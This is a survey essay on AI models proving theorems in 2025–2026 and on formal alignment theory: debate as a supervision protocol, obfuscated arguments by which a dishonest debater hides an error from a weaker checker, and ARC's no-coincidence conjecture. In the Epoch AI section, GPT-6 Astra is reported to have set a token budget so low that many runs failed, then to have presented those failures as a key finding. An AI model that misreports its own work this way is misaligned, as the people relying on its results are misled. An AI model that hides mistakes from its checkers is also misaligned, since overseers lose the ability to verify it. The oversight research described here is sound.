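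Xie found several papers that use constructions close to earlier ones without citing them, even where the summary of the model's reasoning names the earlier source. One is the paper on matrix multiplication, which lowers the upper bound on the exponent from about 2.371 to 9/4. Its proof is only 13 pages long and has a Lean version, but it follows an approach from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li that the new paper does not mention. The proof shows that faster algorithms exist but does not provide one.

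### Memory, quantum circuits and the Fourier transform

L = BPL means that randomness adds no power to a computation with very little memory. Such a computation can store only a few positions in its input, and the theorem gives a way to replace its coin flips with a deterministic calculation that uses about as little memory. Aaronson notes that few doubted the statement, though a community of researchers had been trying to prove it, and the model's proof avoids the pseudorandom generators that one might have expected it to use.

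The result on unitary synthesis went against expectations. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on n qubits in polynomial time if it could query a suitable oracle that gives yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's model proved that a quantum computer always can, but the proof does not give an efficient way to construct the oracle.

The model found a slightly faster method for multiplying two n-digit integers. The best running time had been about n log n, and Aaronson gives the new time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. At n = 1 billion, this saves about one step in three trillion, ignoring constants.

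The model also sped up the Fourier transform by a similarly tiny amount. The transform converts n measurements of a signal, such as a sound, into the strengths of its frequencies. Computing each strength separately takes about n² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, which engineers have used since the 1960s, takes about n log n. At n = 1 billion, the fast method takes about 33 million times fewer steps. The new result shows that the transform can be computed in fewer than n log n steps.

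## What the models did and what people did: the cases compared

The table compares the main cases in order of publication. Most entries are based on accounts by the people or companies that ran the models.

| Case | Date | Model | Who chose the problem | Human input | Time or tokens | Check | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step size of gradient descent | Aug 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Bubeck, from a preprint | The preprint and a two-sentence prompt | 18 minutes | By hand | Nothing; a sharper bound was already public |
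| QMA amplification | Sep 2025 | GPT-5 | Aaronson and Witteveen | Nine prompts, with corrections | Half an hour | By hand | The rest of the proof; a simpler function |
| Gadgets for hardness of approximation | Sep 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Google researchers | Starting theorem and scoring rule | Up to 1,000 seconds per search at first | Exhaustive computer check | Better gadgets, by Ni with Claude |
| Nesterov's method | Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Ryu | Constant filtering of wrong arguments | Three evenings | By hand | Extension to the original method |
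| Learning curves | Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Sellke and Yin, from a published question | The question and three short follow-ups | One attempt | By hand | Editing and introduction |
| Counterexample on greedy assignment | Early 2026 | Gemini | Gemini, from a paper it was given | One prompt | One answer | By hand | Write-up |
| Convex minimization from values | Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Kerger | A ten-page prompt, partly model-written | 148 and 230 minutes | Lean for the first bound, by hand for the second | Bounds for smooth functions |
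| Parallel repetition | Aug 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | OpenAI | Manuscript, written with the model | About $2,000 for ten results | Lean | A much better exponent |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Oct 2026 | Internal Claude | Claude, during a cryptography task | None during the session | 16 million output tokens | Lean | Much shorter proofs |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Oct 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | OpenAI; possibly a subgoal of another task | A prompt on a related question | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result in the release | Lean | Explanations of the new code |
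| Linear programming and Hirsch | Nov 2026 | Undisclosed OpenAI model | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Lean for key claims | Experts began reading the proofs |

### From one function to whole theorems

In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that GPT-5 almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, at least not a correct and good one, but that it could help people get unstuck if they otherwise knew what they were doing (quoted in Willison 2025). This describes the QMA and Nesterov cases well. Eleven months later, a model supplied the entire argument for parallel repetition, and Claude, working on 3SUM, went from the first prompt to the algorithm without human help.

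The models' independence changed less than the length of the proofs. GPT-5 Pro worked alone on the step size in August 2025, with far less guidance than Kerger provided in the July 2026 prompt. GPT-5 Pro's proof fits on a page, while the Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture fills 475 files.

Some cases don't fit a steady progression. GPT-5.2 Pro proved the theorem on learning curves without any ideas from people in December 2025, probably because the question was easier than it looked. Close collaboration continued into the autumn of 2026, when Ye and Liu worked with ChatGPT on the lower bound for preset step sizes. AlphaEvolve falls between these cases, since it searched without supervision but under a rule people had written.

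People still chose nearly all the problems. Gemini and Claude each picked one, but only within a task someone had given them, so neither case tests whether a model can set a research direction. Bubeck sees this as a weakness of the models, which he says "don't have broader agendas" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the proofs use old tools. GPT-5 Pro combined textbook inequalities, and Claude's 3SUM algorithm relies on an identity from 1981. OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old graph problem, is similar. Kerger adapted the prompt published for that problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s.

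Bloom guesses that people tried the natural version of the key step, saw it fail and gave up, while the model kept trying small variations. Some of that persistence came from the prompt, which told the model to assume that a proof existed, not to answer that the problem was open, and to work for at least eight hours before giving up, though it needed less than one.

A tool can also be old but unfamiliar to the people working on the problem. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson noted that most people had been trying to prove Erdős right, and that the counterexample requires algebraic number theory, which few discrete geometers know. He wondered whether AI was picking "medium-hanging fruits" that people had missed for contingent reasons. According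 to Nature, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared the AI's strategy on a different Erdős problem, about sets of integers, to a chess opening nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention".

The Unique Games proof is harder to explain this way, because Moshkovitz considers its code completely new. Bubeck offers a possible reason why a model found it first. He thinks AI has an advantage with sophisticated constructions, having found it exhausting to keep the many parts of his own proofs consistent with one another. Someone may still find a precursor to the code, as readers of Aaronson's blog did for GPT-5's function in the QMA proof.

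### Checking a proof and understanding it

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take more than 200 days, but nobody has to do this because Lean has checked every line.

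People do have to read the formal statement, but it can be very short. OpenAI's October release contained a weaker theorem about the same problem, and Leech and colleagues note that its statement takes nine lines and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library. They also wrote, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the collection's formal statements matched the original problems.

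People who understand a proof can do more with it. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture raised the exponent from 1 to about 1 + 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin soon raised it to about 1.014. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove another old conjecture, about sums and products, for real numbers, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. The shorter 3SUM proof by Chan and colleagues also gave new results on k-SUM.

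AI can simplify proofs too. Karingula and Lovett used AI agents to shorten part of the 3SUM proof. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and does mathematics in his free time, credits AI with most of the ideas in many of his recent papers, but says his final proofs are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. The models' drafts are often poor. Hairer complained to Johnson that AI "doesn't write in an honest way" and that convincing yourself a proof is right takes a lot of effort.

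Mathematicians have traditionally understood the arguments in their papers and taken responsibility for them. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) therefore recommends that proofs a person understands go through journals and talks as usual. If nobody understands a proof, the company should have a model rewrite it in conventional style, formalize it where possible, and pay for the work of understanding it. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions, rather than the companies, to decide who gets that money.

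### How often the models fail

Researchers can't judge from a list of solved problems how likely a model is to solve the next one. OpenAI called its ten results from August "a selection" and didn't say how many problems it had tried. The pseudonymous theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor that the total was about 500, which would mean a success rate of about 2 percent.

Better figures exist for some sets of problems:

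| Set of problems | Date | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems, Google DeepMind | Jan 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Open Erdős problems stated in formal logic, Google DeepMind | May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| First Proof, second batch, four AI systems | Jun 2026 | 10 | 7 by at least one system | 70% |
| Open problems chosen by OpenAI | Oct 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, including partial results | 9% |

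The rate in the last row drops to about 6 percent when counting only full solutions. The rates for open problems rise over the year, but the sets of problems differ too much to measure how quickly the models improved. None of the sets is limited to theoretical computer science, optimization or learning theory.

First Proof has a much higher rate partly because its organizers chose problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Each problem therefore had a proof that people could find, which may not be true of an open problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the first batch, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the second batch.

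Checking whether a solution is new also takes work. In January's search, Google DeepMind's team also found nine solutions that were already in the literature, more than twice the number of new ones. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Two months later, a student posted an AI proof of another Erdős problem and learned within hours that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

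The usual reply is that one correct proof shows that a model can produce such a proof, however many attempts failed. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* accepts this and calls the results so far an existence proof. Aaronson points out that people also rarely publish their failures. This reply answers anyone who doubts that the models can do research mathematics, but it doesn't help someone with a particular problem and a limited budget. The May team reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for each attempt, the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000 each, counting failed attempts.

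Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, is building benchmarks to provide the missing denominator, the number of problems attempted. One consists of open problems that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it includes only problems for which a program can verify a proposed solution. This restriction probably favors constructions over theorems about every possible algorithm. Another benchmark contains 68 Erdős problems, none with a known solution as of August 2026. Epoch AI warns that these problems don't represent all fields of mathematics, but a fixed list prevents a company from dropping the problems its model can't solve from the count.

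### Who decides what appears, and when

Until July 2026, most of the cases in the table involved publicly available models, so outsiders could try similar prompts. Since August, the largest results have come from internal models. This makes claims about how a model found a proof much harder to test, though it doesn't affect the proofs themselves.

OpenAI kept testing such models on open problems although AGMAI had asked companies to stop. More than two dozen Fields medalists had also warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

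OpenAI partly followed AGMAI's other recommendations. It published the number of problems it had tried. AGMAI had asked for prompts and reasoning summaries for every result, but OpenAI gave them for only ten. AGMAI also wanted the papers in a repository that no AI company controls. OpenAI put them in its own GitHub repository and says it is looking for a community-hosted alternative.

In the 15 days between OpenAI's announcement that its model had solved more than 100 problems and the October release, a researcher with an unfinished proof couldn't know whether the problem was on the list. AGMAI asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but also to search the literature and improve the writing first, which takes time.

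Under a new plan in place by late October, OpenAI handed three results, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to experts it calls "shepherds", who are to complete the work (Pearl 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet’s 3 More Math and Science Results*). This could fix the writing, but the company still decides which results to hand over.

Competition between companies makes it harder to wait before releasing a result. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, that no formula-like circuit of polynomial size, built from additions and multiplications, can compute the permanent. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the lower bounds, ignoring constants, as n to the power (log n)^(1/3) for Anthropic's proof and n to the power (log n)^(1/4) for OpenAI's. For n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the exponents are 10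 and about 5.6. Two proofs with different bounds are good evidence that the ability to find such a proof isn't limited to one company's model. It is unclear whether OpenAI had been holding its proof back or produced it after seeing Anthropic's.

### Credit and priority

Bloom traces the main ideas in the cycle double cover proof back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper didn't mention. He doubts that the model found them independently, because it usually starts by searching for related papers and reading them. AGMAI recommends that companies cite whoever introduced an idea first, even if the model rediscovered it, so the citation doesn't depend on how the model found the idea.

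This is probably the easiest of the complaints to fix. Models have been good at finding forgotten papers since at least October 2025, so a company can use a model to search for the sources that a new proof leaves out. AGMAI concedes that the result may not meet the standard expected of mathematicians, but doesn't accept this as a reason not to try.

Readers also need to know what the model contributed. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should require detailed statements about AI use. According to the essay's own opening disclosure, GPT-5.6 Sol helped with facts, forgotten words and the bibliography, and a person did all the writing. Statements this specific would have made it much easier to compare the human input in several of the cases above.

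Disputes about priority are more difficult because Lean can confirm a theorem but can't show who had heard about whose work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that he and Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had made significant progress on it the month before. He also alleged that rumors of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish. *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) describes the dispute as a new kind of scientific arms race.

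Mathematicians fought over priority long before AI, and the rumors about unique games led Minzer's group to share a theorem earlier, though in rough form. But people who fear a leak have a reason to stop discussing unfinished work. Huxiu adds that the risk of being overtaken at any moment leaves young researchers with fewer safe topics. A doctoral student who loses a year's work to an AI model is much worse off than a tenured professor.

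### How theorists' work has changed

Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore" once AI can. Even so, he expects many and maybe most good mathematicians to use AI. On the day he received the Fields Medal in July, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

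In an *IEEE Spectrum* interview quoted by Willison (2026), Terence Tao said he expects "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines divide up complex problems, with people taking the creative parts and AI most of the technical work. Moshkovitz imagined a similar future on the night she read the Unique Games proof. In messages that Aaronson published, she called it "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas" which AI could help check and carry out. In May, Aaronson had worried that mathematicians might be left only with deciding which questions interest them and understanding the models' answers.

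Universities mostly reward people for proving new theorems, which is becoming a poor measure of what people contribute. At a summit in October, 32 mathematicians agreed that hiring and promotion should give more weight to other kinds of work. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends new publication formats for exposition and databases, credit for taking part in large collaborations, and formal libraries that subject experts help build. It also recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice rather than replace it, and warns that many of the changes may mean more work for faculty at first.

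## How far formal alignment theory resembles these fields

Formal alignment theory is mathematical work on definitions, protocols and guarantees for AI systems that pursue what people intend. It draws heavily on complexity theory and learning theory, where AI models have been proving theorems. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson recalls that when he joined OpenAI in 2022, Ilya Sutskever and others argued that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough for safety, and that it matters what people can prove.

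### Debate as a complexity result

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that are too hard for people. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person judges who won. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) model the person as a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems it can decide if both debaters play as well as possible.

The judge alone can decide the problems in P. If one debater presents a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle the problems in NP. Adding a second debater who can reply lets the judge handle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some condition holds?"

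For example, suppose a host assigns 30 wedding guests to three tables, and the other 30 then sit wherever they like. A judge must decide whether the host has a plan that keeps at least 100 pairs of enemies apart no matter where the others sit. Each group has about 200 trillion possible seatings, so the judge can't check them all. In a debate, Alice answers yes and names a plan, Bob names a seating for the other 30, and the judge counts the separated pairs. If the right answer is yes, Alice can name a plan that works against every seating Bob could choose. If it is no, every plan fails against some seating, and Bob will find one. Either way, the debater with the right answer wins, and the judge has looked at only one seating for each group.

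The judge can decide every problem in PSPACE with polynomially many rounds. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A computation with 100 bits of memory can run for about 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it repeats itself. Alice states the result and the contents of the memory halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after about 100 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

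Another example in *AI safety via debate* is counting the primes up to x. There are 25 up to 100. If Alice claims 26, she can be made to split the claim, for instance into 15 primes up to 50 and 11 above. Bob knows there are only 10 above 50 and disputes that half. After at most seven rounds, Alice is defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13.

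*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. If a circuit with s gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob names a gate she got wrong, which takes log₂ s bits, and the judge reads that gate's two inputs and its output. For a million gates, the total is 23 bits. The bound also connects debate to an old problem in complexity theory, proving lower bounds on circuit size. If some problem with n input bits required the judge to read log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would have at least 8n gates, and even such modest lower bounds are notoriously hard to prove for specific problems.

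### Obfuscated arguments

The PSPACE theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, object that the honest debater may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Their protocol avoids this, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form a person could check, instead of only the part in dispute.

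If the debaters' computing power is limited, a dishonest one can hide a mistake where neither of them can find it. Suppose N is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that N isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims that none of them does. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor N, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten again.

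*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments and proposes different rules. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each combination of answers is instead of having to find a mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim to continue with and calls Bob's probability for it too high or too low. She gains in proportion to how far his later estimates, or the human judge's decision in the last round, move in the direction she named, and she loses if they move the other way. The stakes rise each round.

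For the number N, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives every claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will most likely pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. In the next round he will be off by about 1 point, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding the mistake.

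### What the new rules cost

Bob could give the same answer if N were prime. All ten claims would be true and each of his estimates would again be off by only 10 points, but together the estimates would imply that N is certainly not prime. So the guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

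For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. A conclusion that rests on a majority can be more stable. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. The majority is lost only if at least 2 of those 8 are wrong. If exactly 2 of the 8, chosen at random, are wrong, the conclusion always fails, but each of the 8 has only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for debates with d levels of subclaims. If Alice tells the truth, knows a stable argument and can answer all of its subclaims, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. With twelve subclaims at each of five levels and ρ = 4, training takes on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to produce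 a useful signal. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, it would take about 12⁵, or 250,000.

Bob needs more computation than Alice. The proof's estimate of how much more includes a factor of q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and more than 800 billion for twelve, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

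The proof constructs Bob by gradient descent. He starts by treating all answers as equally likely. As long as Alice's strategy can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, a gradient step corrects them, and a standard regret bound limits how many corrections he needs. Nobody can run this procedure, because each step uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

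An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's own probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and became coauthors. The acknowledgments thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs, and mention no AI model.

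None of these debate theorems assumes the hypotheses about 3SUM, shortest paths or 3-SAT that AI models refuted in October 2026. The theorem on prover–estimator debate measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's instead of assuming that some problem is hard. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask for lower bounds on Bob's computation, possibly from fine-grained complexity. That field relied on the 3SUM hypothesis and now has fewer assumptions from which to prove such bounds.

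### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, develops algorithms to explain how neural networks behave. Its post *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes, roughly, that if a circuit has an extremely unlikely property, the property has a short explanation.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and the property in question is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If a circuit scrambled its inputs at random, about 1 in 1,024 of these, or about 1,000, would give an output that also ends in ten zeros. The chance that none would is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with this property presumably has it for a reason.

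ARC conjectures that a polynomial-time algorithm V can check such reasons. V receives a circuit and a polynomial-length advice string. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has some advice string that makes V accept, while 99 percent of random circuits have none.

V may also accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it accepts few random circuits. If V could never make such errors, the advice would have to be a proof that the circuit has the property. For any list of enemies, one can design a circuit that has the property exactly when no seating plan for three tables keeps all enemies apart. The advice would therefore give a short proof in every case where no such plan exists, and most theorists doubt that short proofs always exist.

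For interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, the hope is to extend the conjecture from circuits to trained networks and to properties that matter for safety, such as never giving instructions for a weapon. No test can cover every input. If a similar principle holds for networks, any network that has the safety property for structural reasons also has a short explanation that a program can check. Someone would still have to find that explanation, because the conjecture guarantees only that it exists. It might come from a record of how the network developed. Stony Brook University's *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, the abstract of a lecture by Aaronson, lists short digests of the training process among the ways theory could aid interpretability.

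Moving from circuits to networks requires deciding what a random network is. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes very wide networks with random weights. Their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent if the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies, averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, averages about 0.4, so one has to subtract that amount first.

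### Agents whose model of the world is wrong

Many guarantees in learning theory assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This may not hold for an agent, because it is smaller than the world it acts in.

Suppose an agent can bet on coin tosses or skip them. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The agent considers two hypotheses equally likely: the coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, or 10 percent. In fact, the tosses alternate between heads and tails. The agent skips the first toss, sees heads, and now puts the probability of another heads at 82 percent. It bets on heads and loses. The tails cancels the evidence from the first toss, so the agent again considers the hypotheses equally likely, and the cycle repeats. After 100 tosses, it has lost 50 and its beliefs are the same as at the start.

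Infra-Bayesianism, part of Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic approach to alignment, allows hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. For example, a hypothesis could be that each even-numbered coin toss differs from the toss before it, with no assumption about the odd-numbered ones. Such a hypothesis stands for a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the action with the best guaranteed result across the set. In this example, the agent skips the odd-numbered tosses, bets on the even-numbered ones and wins 50.

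Usually the agent starts with many partial hypotheses and doesn't know which are true. Its regret is the payoff it could have guaranteed if it had known a true hypothesis, minus the payoff it received. Most of the tools for bounding this regret are standard. In *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin advertise a course on bandits, sample complexity and VC dimension as the first part of a path towards infra-Bayesianism.

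AI has already contributed to closely related work. GPT-6 Astra improved a regret bound for robust bandits, which for a million rounds lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the model started from a fully defined problem.

### Which problems have a precise statement

All three areas have open problems that a person or a model could start on today, but each also needs definitions that nobody has settled.

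| Area | Precise enough to work on | Still needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | How much computation Bob needs when arguments are stable | Which kinds of real argument are stable; how to model systematic errors by the judge |
| No-coincidence | ARC's conjecture for reversible circuits | Which properties of a trained network count as surprising |
| Learning theory | The best possible regret for a given set of partial hypotheses | Which hypotheses suit a real agent, and what should count as its reward |

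The right-hand column contains most of what would connect the theorems to real AI systems.

### Who does this research, and how they use AI

Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin studies interpretability, hidden backdoors in neural networks, and how well models perform on data unlike their training data. Aaronson also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" for alignment researchers with problems in theoretical computer science. Some of its members work closely with ARC, and Aaronson's grant supports Li, one of the three researchers who repaired the debate theorem.

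Resolution, a nonprofit led by Irving, is undertaking a larger effort with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment research group. It launched as Sequent but changed its name two weeks later because a formal verification startup already used that name, Irving explains in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs.

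Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research. It plans to have models do informal mathematics, run experiments, and check their work against models from other families. The process would resemble programming with AI, in which people and models gradually build up one large object, more than an autonomous run on a list of Erdős problems. Resolution is not confident that this will work in time. In its grant announcement, it writes that the best models can now make nontrivial theoretical progress, but that it has yet to demonstrate success with semiautomated alignment research.

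### Whether models will quickly settle the stated conjectures

Alignment theory uses much the same skills as the rest of theoretical computer science, so one might expect models to settle its conjectures just as fast. The debate theorem, for example, rests on a regret bound for gradient descent, and a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would, like the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis, consist of an algorithm and its analysis. Resolution also notes that research on explaining networks keeps producing conjectures in complexity theory, which people or methods from other parts of that field may be able to resolve.

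But the success rate on open problems is still low. OpenAI's October release had results for only about one in eleven of the problems the company tried, and some alignment conjectures may be much harder than average. The no-coincidence conjecture, for example, would be true if short proofs existed for every case in which no seating plan works, because V could use them as advice. Disproving the conjecture without further assumptions would therefore show that such proofs don't always exist, which implies P ≠ NP. A disproof based on a hardness assumption is more realistic, though several hardness assumptions have recently turned out to be false.

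Models seem likely to settle some of the stated conjectures soon, but we can't predict which ones from the cases in other fields. Refutations would be useful too, because they would stop people from building safety methods on false conjectures.

### Whether definitions are the hard part

*Resolution* suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. It says that models certainly lack the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. The results in other fields are weak evidence on this point, because nearly all of them are answers to questions people had already stated.

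Models do invent definitions inside proofs. The code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is an impressive example, but it had a clear test, because the proof either works with the code or doesn't. The definition of stability in debate has to make the theorem true, and it also has to fit the arguments that people and AI systems actually use. Lean can check the first requirement, which the original definition failed, but no proof checker can settle the second.

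Epoch AI has tested models on work with less precise goals, using tasks from its own staff's work and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

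In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. But the best average score had risen to 82 percent, so these weaknesses may not last.

Epoch AI's tasks are only indirectly relevant to alignment theory because they don't involve inventing mathematical definitions. But a researcher testing a definition needs to notice when a result comes from a flaw in the setup, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do.

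A precise goal doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen. The models could measure their progress and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the paper's improvement. Models may be better at finding proofs than at research that depends on experiments, and Resolution wants to automate both.

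### Whether theorems about idealized systems help

A correct theorem with good definitions may still not apply to a trained model. One of Aaronson's readers asked whether alignment theory can work without a theory of deep learning. Aaronson replied that theory can contribute in several areas, though probably less than experiments will. He also pointed to cryptography, whose foundations came from theoretical computer science.

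Resolution aims to prove guarantees under stated assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It acknowledges that debate is useless if training can't reach debate's safe outcomes. Optimization has a similar gap between theory and practice, which Huiberts's guarantees based on software manuals are meant to narrow.

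An idealized theorem is more useful if people can observe whether its conclusion holds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could check this using Alice's average reward. If she can't support her answers with stable arguments that she understands, a good enough Bob keeps her average reward below a known threshold, and the developers can see that training has failed. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the threshold is 1/4,096, while the reward for a single round can be as high as 1, so developers would have to average over very many debates. A high reward would be harder to interpret, because Alice might be telling the truth, or training might have failed to produce the Bob that the theorem proves to exist.
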